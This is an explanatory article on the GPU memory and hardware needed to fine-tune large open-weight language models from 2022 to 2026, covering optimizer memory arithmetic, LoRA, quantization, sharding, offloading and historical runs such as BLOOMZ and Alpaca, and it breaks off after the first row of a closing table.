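# The hardware needed to fine-tune large open-weight language models, 2022 to 2026

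## Fine-tuning, GPU memory and the methods that reduce it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on learned numbers called parameters or weights, and a 70B model has 70 billion of them. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine or train it further on data they choose. This further training, called fine-tuning, can add behaviours to the model or remove them.

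Fine-tuning large open-weight models takes much less equipment than it did in 2022, when the largest models required clusters of servers. In March 2024 the research laboratory Answer.AI announced a system that fine-tunes a 70B model on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards (*You can now train a 70b language model at home*, 2024). Training had come to need less fast memory, although the models had not become smaller. The reasons for this relate to what a training program has to keep in memory.

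### What happens in a training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The most common kind of fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a good response, and trains the model to make each response more probable given its prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal as minimising −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the response.

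Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each following the same sequence, which Torroba-Hennigen (2025) describes in slides from MIT. The program runs a batch of examples through the model's layers (the forward pass) and compares the predictions with the target text. It then works backwards through the layers (the backward pass) to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Finally, a procedure called the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error (the update).

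Most people who fine-tune language models use the optimizer Adam or its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, β₁ and β₂ set the length of the averages, and ε prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects m and v during the early steps, and AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The values m and v, which must be kept from one step to the next, are the optimizer state. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so a 70B model needs 140 billion of these values, two for each weight.

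Graphics cards (GPUs) do this arithmetic on data held in their own fast memory. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes relatively little arithmetic, as *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) points out, but the program still has to store the whole model and its optimizer state. Whether a machine is suitable therefore usually depends on how much memory it has.

### The memory sum

Fine-tuning uses GPU memory for four things: weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The memory needed for the first three depends only on the number of parameters and the bytes stored for each. Taking a gigabyte as a billion bytes, a billion parameters need 1 GB at one byte each and 2 GB at two bytes each.

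Current models normally store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a 65B model takes 130 GB before training starts. The gradients take another 2 bytes per parameter. Adam's two averages usually take 32 bits each, which adds 8 bytes. The total is 12 bytes per parameter, which *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives as a minimum. For a 65B model, that comes to 780 GB. *QLORA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) likewise puts ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65B Llama model at more than 780 GB.

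| Term | Bytes per parameter | 7B | 65B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 130 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 130 GB | 140 GB |
| Optimizer state (m and v), 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB | 520 GB | 560 GB |
| Sum | 12 | 84 GB | 780 GB | 840 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | 260 GB | 280 GB |
| Sum with master copy | 16 | 112 GB | 1,040 GB | 1,120 GB |

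Many publications use 16 bytes instead of 12. The convention goes back to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which counts a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master copy. This copy preserves small updates that would be lost to rounding in 16 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the values closest to 0.02 are about 0.0001 away from it, so a weight of 0.02 that should change by 0.00001 rounds back to 0.02. The master copy accumulates such changes until they are large enough to register in 16 bits. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) and *SlideDP* (2026) both include a master copy in their 16 bytes. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* also reaches 16 bytes, but by storing everything in 32 bits, at 4 bytes each for weight, gradient, m and v.

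Both numbers depend on how the training state is stored. *ChunkFT* (2026) also keeps the gradients in 32 bits and counts 18 bytes per parameter. Torroba-Hennigen gives 560 GB for a 70B model, or 8 bytes per parameter, because he assumes a 16-bit optimizer state. Newer optimizers need even less memory; *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, compresses AdamW's 16 bytes to 7. Two memory figures for the same model are comparable only if they follow the same convention. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a much-used guide to these calculations, also gives a figure of 12 bytes, but that figure covers only the optimizer (master copy, m and v) and excludes the weights and gradients.

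Activations follow a different rule, since they grow with the amount of text in a batch. EleutherAI gives a formula which for a single GPU reduces to

s · b · h · L · (34 + 5 · a · s / h) bytes,

where s is the number of tokens in an example, b the number of examples in a batch, h the width of a layer, L the number of layers and a the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of width 8,192 with 64 heads. One example of 512 tokens then needs about 18 GB, and one of 4,096 tokens about 520 GB. The second figure is so much larger because part of the formula rises with the square of the length.

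Hardly anyone stores all of these activations. Gradient checkpointing, which *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) applied to deep networks, saves the activations at only a few points in the model and discards the others. During the backward pass, the program recomputes the discarded activations from the nearest saved point. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) gives the tradeoff as 30% more computation for over 80% less activation memory. If the program saves only the input of each layer, EleutherAI's formula becomes 2 · s · b · h · L, and the 4,096-token example needs about 5 GB, plus working space for the one layer being recomputed.

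All these figures are minimums. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 3 GB for its weights but at least 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state together. A batch of 32 examples of about a thousand tokens adds some 60 GB of activations, or 8 GB with checkpointing, and temporary buffers can take 6 GB more. Memory also fragments, and in extreme cases their programs ran out of memory with over 30% still free because no single free block was large enough. This overhead matters in practice. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a 22 GB card, enough in theory for 1.4 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, but limited full fine-tuning to models with fewer than half a billion.

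### Four ways to shrink or move the sum

Training fewer numbers is the oldest of the remedies in wide use today. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where a layer has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA computes with W₀ + BA, and B has d rows and r columns, A r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers against 67 million in the original, or 0.4%. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer state, so these two terms almost vanish. The frozen weights stay in memory at full size. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report a fall from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and 350 GB is exactly 2 bytes per parameter. (Their starting point is a lean one, as the 12-byte count would give 2.1 TB.)

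LoRA reduces activation memory much less, because the backward pass still has to run through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. *ChunkFT* reports that, with checkpointing on, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA took 14.2 GB with one example per batch, hardly more than the weights alone, and 64.9 GB with 64. Ordinary full fine-tuning ran out of memory even with one example per batch.

Quantization reduces the memory taken up by the weights, which LoRA does not. It stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. A simple version divides a block of weights by the largest absolute value in the block, rounds each result to the nearest of a few fixed levels (4 bits allow 16 of them) and stores the levels together with the scaling constant for the block. At half a byte per parameter, a 7B model takes 3.5 GB, a 65B model 32.5 GB and a 70B model 35 GB. These estimates are somewhat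 low, as Dettmers and colleagues measured about 5 GB for a 4-bit 7B model. Ordinary training does not work on quantized weights because, with only 16 levels, a small step leaves a weight unchanged. QLoRA instead keeps the 4-bit weights frozen and trains a 16-bit adapter on top of them. With a number format designed for the purpose, it reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB.

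Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), part of the PyTorch software library, splits the memory requirement across several GPUs. *Getting Started with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2)*, by Feng, Constable and Mao, describes it as sharding the parameters, gradients and optimizer states so that each GPU holds only its own slice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the process for one layer in a training step. The GPUs exchange slices until each has the complete layer, run their own share of the batch through it and drop the slices that belong to the others. In the backward pass they reassemble the layer, compute gradients and add them up so that each GPU keeps only the part for its own slice. The total memory for weights, gradients and optimizer states does not change, but it is divided evenly among the GPUs. Activations stay on the GPU that computed them. A 70B model at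 16 bytes per parameter still needs 140 GB on each of eight GPUs.

An older approach puts the first few layers on one card, the next few on another, and so on. This also makes a large model fit, but the cards work in turn. *You can now train a 70b language model at home* notes that with eight cards, seven-eighths of the computing power is idle at any moment. FSDP keeps all the cards busy at once but requires constant data transfer between them.

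Offloading can move any part of the memory requirement off the GPU, but it doesn't reduce the total. The program keeps weights or training state in host memory, the computer's main memory, or on disk, and copies them to the GPU when the computation needs them. In the MegaTrain system of Yuan and colleagues, the weights, gradients and optimizer state all stay in host memory, the GPU receives the model layer by layer, and the computer's main processor carries out the Adam update. Offloading slows training because these transfers are much slower than reads from the GPU's own memory. An H200, a data-centre card, reads its own memory at 4.8 TB per second, while a common type of connection between host memory and GPU carries about 26 GB per second. At that speed, transferring the 140 GB of a 70B model once takes more than five seconds, and every training step requires at least two transfers. Large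 batches reduce the delay per token because each transfer serves more tokens.

### Classes of hardware

The machines people use for fine-tuning fall into a few classes, which for this purpose differ mainly in memory. The last three columns of the table show that memory divided by the bytes per parameter calculated above, with nothing set aside for activations, adapters or buffers.

| Class | Example | GPU memory | Full fine-tuning (12 bytes) | LoRA, 16-bit weights (2 bytes) | LoRA, 4-bit weights (0.5 byte) |
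|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | RTX 3090 or 4090 | 24 GB | 2B | 12B | 48B |
| Workstation card | RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 4B | 24B | 96B |
| Data-centre card | H100 | 80 GB | 6.6B | 40B | 160B |
| Eight-card server | eight H100s | 640 GB | 53B | 320B | 1,280B |
| Cluster | two or more such servers | 1,280 GB and up | 106B and up | 640B and up | 2,560B and up |
| Desktop with unified memory | Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared with the main processor | 10.6B | 64B | 256B |

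Newer cards hold more memory than the examples here. The RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming card, has 32 GB, and the H200 has 141 GB. In a desktop with unified memory, the GPU and the main processor share one pool. This pool is larger than a gaming card's memory, but it is slower, the operating system takes part of it, and there is no separate host memory to offload to.

In practice, the largest model a GPU can fine-tune is well below these ceilings. Dettmers and colleagues calculated that fine-tuning a 33B model with 4-bit weights, checkpointing and one 512-token example at a time takes 24.7 GB, about 50% more than the 16.5 GB the weights alone should take at half a byte each. A 24 GB gaming card can in theory hold a 48B model in that format, but the 33B model exceeded the card's memory by less than a gigabyte and needed a form of offloading to run on it.

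## What "minimum hardware" means

A 24 GB card can fine-tune a 33B model only if the program can move some data to host memory. Published claims about hardware often leave out such conditions. A usable definition has to include them, so the minimum hardware for a model here means the least equipment on which someone has completed a stated kind of fine-tuning of that model within a stated time.

The definition requires a completed run because calculated memory requirements tend to be too low. This definition also makes every minimum provisional, since someone may later do the same job with less hardware.

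### What a claim has to state

A complete claim about minimum hardware includes the model, the kind of training, the example length, the batch size, the GPU memory, the host memory and the training time.

The documentation of torchtune, a fine-tuning library built on PyTorch, lists the peak memory use of three kinds of training for Llama 3.1 8B on one RTX 4090. Full fine-tuning used 18.9 GiB, LoRA 16.2 GiB and QLoRA 7.4 GiB. (A GiB, or binary gigabyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) Full fine-tuning can stay that far below 12 bytes per parameter because the library saves memory in several ways. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them: discarding each gradient as soon as it has updated its weight, and storing the optimizer state in 8 bits.

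On an RTX A6000, which has twice the memory, full fine-tuning of the same model used 37.4 GiB and LoRA used 30.3 GiB. The settings must have differed between the two cards, but the table has no column for batch size or sequence length. An earlier torchtune table, which did include these settings, lists 12.3 GB for QLoRA training of Llama 2 7B on an RTX 4090, with batches of four examples and a sequence length of 2,048 tokens.

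Sequence length can matter more than the choice of card. Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning on one or a few GPUs, publishes the longest sequence that fits in a given amount of GPU memory. For Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA and one example per batch, the limit is 2,972 tokens in 8 GB and 78,475 in 24 GB. For Llama 3.3 70B, the limit is 12,106 tokens in 48 GB and 89,389 in 80 GB.

These limits also assume enough host memory, because Unsloth moves saved activations there. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Fine-tune Llama 3.3 with Unsloth*, calculate the amount as tokens × layers × layer width × 2 bytes. For the 70B model, an 89,000-token example needs about 117 GB of host memory (they give 109 GB, in binary gigabytes), while a 512-token example needs 0.7 GB. Moving the weights themselves to host memory requires far more, and a 671B model can take more than a terabyte.

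### Four meanings of "can fine-tune"

A statement that a machine can fine-tune a model may mean any of four things:

- The model and its training state fit in memory.
- The run finishes in a useful time.
- The tuned model is as good as one tuned on larger hardware.
- An ordinary user can repeat the run with packaged software.

A run may fit in memory and still take too long. For a 70B model kept in host memory, the transfers in each training step take about 11 seconds over a common type of connection. For 10,000 examples, the transfers alone take about 30 hours at one example per step, but less than an hour at 32 per step, provided the GPU has room for the larger batch.

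A run that fits in memory doesn't guarantee quality either. Unsloth advises against 4-bit QLoRA for the Qwen3.5 models because quantization alters them more than usual. Someone with a small card could complete such a run but get a worse model than 16-bit LoRA would have produced on a larger card.

Even a run without that problem may produce a model that isn't worth using. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single 8 GB card, both by prompting and with QLoRA. The task was to identify which of 19 human values a sentence expresses. The models did worse than a group of much smaller DeBERTa text classifiers voting together. The small card may not be the cause, because the comparison didn't include the same models tuned on larger cards.

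Users may also lack the host memory or disk space to repeat a run that fits on their GPU. Unsloth says Qwen3-30B-A3B needs 17.5 GB of GPU memory, but the user has to download the full 16-bit version, about 60 GB, and convert it to 4 bits while loading it. Unsloth warns that some users' machines won't be able to do this.

Where no such obstacle exists, packaged software makes repetition easy. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* describes a desktop program that lets the user pick a model and a dataset, adjust the settings, start the training and export the result without writing code.

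The choice of software can also determine whether a run fits in memory. In Unsloth's tests, the standard Hugging Face libraries ran out of memory with an 8B model on 8 GB, while Unsloth's own software had room for almost 3,000 tokens. When Obozov and colleagues tried to fully fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on eight H100s, Axolotl, another fine-tuning package, ran out of memory. Their own library, torchtune, also ran out until they turned on checkpointing, and then it used about 75 GB of each card's 80 GB. The run failed again when they added a loss calculation that normally saves memory. Developers may know their own product's settings better than a rival's, so a failure under Axolotl doesn't prove that an Axolotl expert would fail.

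### The standard job

Training programs usually report their speed in tokens per second. NVIDIA calculates this speed by multiplying the sequence length by the number of examples in a batch across all GPUs, then dividing by the seconds per step. The training time is the total number of tokens divided by this speed.

Comparing machines requires a fixed amount of work. The standard job is one pass over 10,000 examples of 512 tokens, or 5.12 million tokens, so

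hours = 5,120,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second) ≈ 1,422 / tokens per second.

A machine must process about 119 tokens per second to finish overnight (12 hours) and 8.5 to finish within a week. The table applies the formula to published speeds. Obozov and colleagues report speed per GPU, so the 70B row multiplies their 352 tokens per second by eight.

| Model and training | Hardware | Software | Tokens per second | Standard job |
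|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | one RTX 4090 | torchtune | 1,650 | 52 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | one RTX 4090 | torchtune | 3,083 | 28 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QLoRA | one RTX 4090 | torchtune | 2,413 | 35 min |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | one H100 | torchtune | 2,745 | 31 min |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | one H100 | Unsloth | 1,836 | 46 min |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | one H100 | Axolotl | 1,609 | 53 min |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full | eight H100s | torchtune | 2,817 | 30 min |

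These times are rough. The H100 is a much faster card than the RTX 4090 but was slightly slower on LoRA, so the two tests can't have used comparable settings. One likely reason is that Obozov and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a public set of mostly short instructions and responses, which leave much of a GPU's capacity idle. When they packed several examples into each 2,048-token sequence, full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B on one H100 sped up from 3,037 to 8,094 tokens per second. That would cut the standard job from 28 minutes to under 11, but peak memory rose from 64 to 76 GB. The 0.6B model's speedup was almost twelvefold.

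The formula also leaves out setup time. Unsloth warns that compiling the code can take five minutes or longer before training reaches full speed, which is noticeable in a half-hour job.

### A 1.5B model on an 8 GB card

*Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) measured memory use and speed on an RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card with 8 GB. Avinash trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a subset of Alpaca in three configurations, all with checkpointing on. Two used PagedAdamW, a version of AdamW that stores its state in 8 bits and can move it to host memory when the card is full. The labels fp16 and bf16 are two 16-bit number formats.

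| Batch size | Maximum length | Optimizer | Format | Peak GPU memory | Tokens per second | Standard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | AdamW | fp16 | 6.2 GB | 500 | 2.8 h |
| 2 | 2,048 | PagedAdamW | fp16 | 8.1 GB | 628 | 2.3 h |
| 2 | 1,024 | PagedAdamW | bf16 | 7.9 GB | 360 | 3.9 h |

An 8 GB card can fine-tune a 1.5B model, and at these speeds it would finish the standard job in an afternoon. The speeds are slightly overstated, because Avinash subtracts a 60-second warm-up from the running time but counts tokens from the whole run. Without the subtraction, the fastest configuration drops from 628 to 589 tokens per second.

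Avinash's token counts don't support his further conclusion that 2,048-token training is feasible on this card. The runs with maximum lengths of 2,048 and 1,024 tokens each processed exactly 573,206 tokens, so no example can have been longer than 1,024. The average example was about 164 tokens long. The 512-token run processed slightly fewer tokens per pass, which suggests that it cut at least one example at the limit. Its peak memory use of 6.2 GB therefore probably covers a 512-token example, the length in the standard job.

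He credits the paged optimizer with the 25% gain in speed between the first two configurations, but the batch size also doubled. The drop from fp16 to bf16 is a cleaner comparison because the maximum length made no difference to the data. However, it uses only one run of each.

Avinash leaves out several details that a complete claim needs. The computer had 96 GB of host memory, but he doesn't report how much of it the runs used or how many bits each frozen weight took. He also switched evaluation off, so the study contains no evidence about the quality of the tuned models. His energy figure of 0.15 joules per token for the fastest run assumes that the card drew 95 watts. At that rate, the standard job would use roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

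### How far to trust published minimums

The software maker Unsloth publishes a widely repeated table of hardware requirements. It calls its numbers the "absolute minimum" but notes that some models need more. The bytes per parameter in this selection are calculated from those numbers.

| Model size | QLoRA, 4-bit | Bytes per parameter | LoRA, 16-bit | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5 GB | 0.71 | 19 GB | 2.7 |
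| 8B | 6 GB | 0.75 | 22 GB | 2.8 |
| 14B | 8.5 GB | 0.61 | 33 GB | 2.4 |
| 27B | 22 GB | 0.81 | 64 GB | 2.4 |
| 70B | 41 GB | 0.59 | 164 GB | 2.3 |
| 405B | 237 GB | 0.59 | 950 GB | 2.3 |

Unsloth doesn't give the sequence length, batch size, adapter size, host memory or training time for these figures, or the quality of the result. The figures probably don't come from one consistent set of tests, because the QLoRA figure for a 27B model is 2.6 times the figure for a 14B model, which is more than half its size.

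Some other figures are higher than the table's, and some are lower. Obozov and colleagues measured 16.8 GB for LoRA on an 8B model with Unsloth's own software, well below the stated minimum of 22 GB. For QLoRA on an 8B model, torchtune's documentation lists 7.4 GiB, while Unsloth lists 6 GB. Unsloth's guide to Qwen3.8-27B lists 24 GB for QLoRA and more than 36 GB for LoRA, while the table lists 22 and 64 GB. At 2 bytes each, 27 billion weights take 54 GB, so 36 GB is either a very loose lower limit or requires storing some weights in fewer bits or outside the GPU.

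Unsloth gives more detail for its sequence-length figures, but it probably didn't measure each one separately. For the 8B model, each extra gigabyte between 8 and 80 GB adds the same 4,719 tokens. Measured limits would vary a little, so Unsloth most likely calculated most of the rows from a straight line. That line reaches zero tokens at 7.4 GB, which is again more than the 6 GB in the table of minimums. Unsloth tested the 70B model on an 80 GB card, so the 48 GB figure isn't proof of a run on a 48 GB card.

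A measured memory peak with stated settings is better evidence that a run fits, but it still has limits if researchers measured it on a larger card. Obozov and colleagues recorded a peak of 17.2 GB for LoRA on an 8B model with torchtune, which suggests that a 24 GB card would be enough. However, they used an H100, and its speed can't be used to predict how long the run would take on the smaller card.

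Tutorials are more useful for judging whether others can repeat a run, because they include the commands. PyTorch's tutorial for LoRA on Llama 3 8B reports an observed peak of 18.5 GB and recommends a 24 GB card. Tunix's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA/QLoRA on NVIDIA GPUs* recommends at least 16 GB for QLoRA, nearly three times Unsloth's figure. Such recommendations usually leave spare memory and follow the sizes of cards on sale, so they can be much higher than the true minimum.

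When another company repeats a stated hardware minimum, that adds little evidence for it. NVIDIA states that a single Blackwell GPU can fine-tune models of up to 40 billion parameters, and describes a test on an RTX 5090 with 32 GB. This is consistent with Unsloth's table, which lists 30 GB for a 40B model. But NVIDIA's benchmark for that card covers an 8B model and lists 80 GB of GPU memory, which is more than twice what an RTX 5090 has and is the same figure as in Unsloth's own results.

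## Server nodes and clusters, 2022 to early 2023

The main evidence for 2022 comes from papers and model cards (the pages that describe released models), where teams listed the machines they used. Most of these teams had more hardware than the job required, so their figures are upper limits on what a model needed.

### The largest open models

In November 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, presented BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of its 176B model BLOOM. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a dataset covering 46 languages to train the model so that it could follow instructions for tasks outside its training. The model card lists 288 A100s (the data-centre GPU before the H100) with 80 GB of memory each, in 36 servers. The run covered 2.09 billion tokens, but the model card doesn't give its duration.

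Those 288 GPUs held four copies of the model. BigScience spread the layers of each copy over 72 GPUs, and each copy processed its own share of every batch. One copy on nine servers would have been enough to train the model, and the other 27 made the run faster.

Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) also gives 72 as the number of A100s needed to fine-tune BLOOM, compared with eight to run it. It puts the price of an A100 at about $15,000, so 72 would cost more than a million dollars. Hugging Face worked with BigScience on BLOOM, so it probably took the number from BigScience's layout and didn't look for the smallest one that worked. Seventy-two A100s have 5,760 GB of memory, about twice the 2,816 GB that BLOOM's weights, gradients and optimizer state take at 16 bytes per parameter. In theory, five eight-GPU servers could hold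 these and leave 384 GB for activations.

The card for the smallest BLOOMZ model is even less useful as a guide to the hardware needed. A copy of the card on Hugging Face lists 64 A100s for a model of 560 million parameters, which takes about 9 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The same card describes a layout with one copy of the model on one GPU. At least one of these entries must be wrong or refer to something other than the fine-tuning run.

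In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2022) fine-tuned the company's OPT models on more than 1,500 language tasks written as instructions. The 175B model took 72 hours on 128 A100s with 40 GB each, and the 30B model took 19 hours on 64 of them. Both runs covered about 2 billion tokens. The team used FSDP with tensor parallelism, which divides individual weight matrices among GPUs.

The standard job needs far more GPUs for memory than for speed. The 175B run used 9,216 GPU-hours for about 390 times as many tokens. At that rate, the standard job would take about 24 GPU-hours, so two A100s would finish it overnight. But the model's training state takes 2,800 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and two of these cards hold only 80 GB. Holding the training state takes 70 cards, not counting memory for activations.

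The 30B model needs 480 GB by the same count, which would fit in one server with eight 80 GB cards. Iyer and colleagues had good reason to use 64 smaller cards, because before the final runs they compared well over a dozen mixtures of training data, each with its own 30B run. Each comparison took 19 hours and would have taken more than three days on a quarter of the GPUs.

### A 20B model and rented servers

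GPT-NeoX-20B, which the research group EleutherAI released in February 2022, was small enough to fit on a single large server. Black, Biderman and colleagues trained it from scratch on 12 servers, each with eight 40 GB A100s (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). Each server held a complete copy of the weights, while the ZeRO method spread the optimizer state over several servers. This arrangement kept the heaviest data traffic inside each server, where the connections between GPUs are fastest.

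Full fine-tuning of a 20B model takes 320 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. That is all the memory of one such server and leaves nothing for activations, so a comfortable run needed two of them or one with 80 GB cards. Black and colleagues recommend two RTX 3090 Ti gaming cards for generating text with the model, but say only that fine-tuning takes "significantly more compute".

A later run used about as much hardware as this estimate suggests. The company Together fine-tuned the model for conversation on 43 million instructions, according to its card for *GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B*, released in March 2023. PromptLayer's third-party summary of the same name lists two groups of eight A100s and an 8-bit version of AdamW. Storing each of Adam's two averages in 8 bits would reduce the 320 GB to 200 GB. If the summary is right, one server could have held the model, and the second mainly saved time on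 a very large dataset.

People without a server could pay someone else to do the training. Less than two weeks after EleutherAI announced the model, Forefront offered to fine-tune it for customers (*How To Fine-Tune GPT-NeoX*, 2022). Customers uploaded text files and chose settings such as the number of passes over the data. CoreWeave, the cloud company that had supplied EleutherAI's GPUs, published a guide, *Fine-Tune GPT-NeoX 20B with Determined AI*, for customers who wanted to run the training themselves on rented machines.

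### GPT-J in 8 bits

The first sign of a large drop in hardware requirements came from GPT-J-6B, a smaller EleutherAI model. Full fine-tuning of a 6B model takes 96 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, but a group called Hivemind published an 8-bit version that people could fine-tune on a single gaming card with about 11 GB, such as a GTX 1080 Ti. The oldest files in Hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit* appear to date from about the end of 2021, well over a year before QLoRA took the same approach with 4-bit weights.

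The model card, *Quantized EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b with 8-bit weights*, describes a program that freezes the large weight matrices and stores them in 8 bits, which reduces the model to about 6 GB. The program converts each matrix back to 16 or 32 bits just before using it, so the arithmetic stays precise. An 8-bit version of Adam updates the LoRA adapters and, optionally, a few other small sets of weights. Converting the weights makes training 1% to 10% slower, on top of the slowdown from gradient checkpointing.

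Hivemind tested the 8-bit model on Wikipedia text and found that it predicted the text about as well as the original. This test measures the loss from quantization, but not the quality of a model after fine-tuning. The model card also omits the sequence length and training time. Some evidence suggests that other people could repeat the method. In the discussion thread *load_in_8bit fine-tuning requires more memory than this notebook*, a user reports fine-tuning the model on Google Colab, but being unable to load the result in another notebook because of conflicting software versions. Another user adapted the code to a 7.1B version of BLOOM in *Example of Fine-tuning 7.1 billion Bloom with 8-bit weights*.

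Hugging Face added support for 8-bit models to its widely used Transformers library in August 2022, through a setting called load_in_8bit. This method did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits as well. It kept unusually large intermediate values (magnitude 6 or more) in 16 bits, because rounding them had damaged earlier 8-bit models above about 6 billion parameters. In Hugging Face's tests, the method let BLOOM run on four 80 GB A100s instead of eight, with almost no change in its benchmark scores.

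The 8-bit loading feature was designed for generating text, as one commenter explained in the forum thread *Fine-tuning with load_in_8bit and inference without load_in_8bit possible?* to someone who wanted to train GPT-J with it. The Colab user had also tried training with it and ran out of memory as soon as training started. The feature also required a newer generation of GPU than the 1080 Ti. By March 2023, people could combine 8-bit loading with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters, so anyone who could use these libraries no longer needed a specially converted model. Hivemind's card now refers readers to the built-in feature.

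### Alpaca on a server and on a gaming card

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models from 7B to 65B. On 13 March a Stanford team published *Alpaca*, a fine-tuned version of the smallest one (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started with 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for three hours on eight 80 GB A100s, which they priced at less than $100 from most cloud providers. In a blind comparison, the team's five students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

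The 112 GB needed for a 7B model fits on two A100s, so eight were far more than necessary. Two cards would have taken about 12 hours to do the same work. Taori and colleagues note that the training could be more efficient, but at less than $100 a run they had little to gain from improving it. Three days later, *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* (Willison, 2023) linked to instructions from the company Replicate, which had repeated the training and said it required "one or more A100s for a few hours".

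A version for gaming cards had appeared even sooner. On 14 March, one day after Stanford's announcement, the programmer tloen published *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), which trained LoRA adapters on the Stanford data using PEFT and the 8-bit library bitsandbytes. The project page put the training time at under five hours on a consumer GPU, the RTX 4090. That card has 24 GB of memory, while the Stanford server had 640 GB. Tloen's own run had not finished when the project was published, but by that evening the page linked to a trained model that visitors could try.

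The smaller run did not fully replace the larger one. It trained adapters instead of all the weights, and although its author hoped for quality similar to text-davinci-003, evaluation was still on the to-do list. The project came together quickly because LoRA was almost two years old, 8-bit weights had worked for GPT-J, and Stanford had published the data, so only a strong 7B model had been missing. The code downloaded LLaMA's weights from a copy on Hugging Face, and the to-do list also included better disclaimers about using LLaMA without Meta's permission.

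### Why a 65B model needed more than one server

Ordinary full fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model takes at least 780 GB of GPU memory, and a server with eight 80 GB A100s has only 640 GB. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves room for activations. But each copy of the model then spans both servers, so some of the traffic that Black and colleagues kept inside a server must pass over the network. The clusters that trained large models had special high-speed networks for such traffic.

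Few groups owned such equipment. Sixteen A100s cost about $240,000 at Hugging Face's price, not counting the servers and network. Meta had its own clusters, and EleutherAI got its servers from CoreWeave. BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that the French government provides. BLOOM's model card on Hugging Face lists 384 A100s for training and 32 in reserve. Other groups could rent 16 A100s if a cloud company had two connected servers available. The Stanford team's price works out to about $4 or less per GPU-hour, so renting them would have cost at most about $67 an hour.

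Only ordinary full fine-tuning of the 65B model needed a second server. For LoRA, the frozen 16-bit weights fit easily in one server, and in 8 bits they took 65 GB, which could in principle fit on a single 80 GB A100. Alpaca-LoRA's to-do list included support for the 65B model from the first day. Within a few months, QLoRA made it possible to train adapters for the model on one 48 GB card, and a method called LOMO made full fine-tuning possible on eight gaming cards.

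The table lists the runs whose hardware is known. The last column gives memory at 16 bytes per parameter for full fine-tuning, 10 with 8-bit AdamW, and 1 for LoRA on 8-bit weights, excluding activations, adapters and buffers.

| Date | Model | Kind of training | Hardware used | Total GPU memory | Calculated need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2022 | GPT-J-6B | LoRA, 8-bit weights | one 11 GB gaming card | 11 GB | 6 GB |
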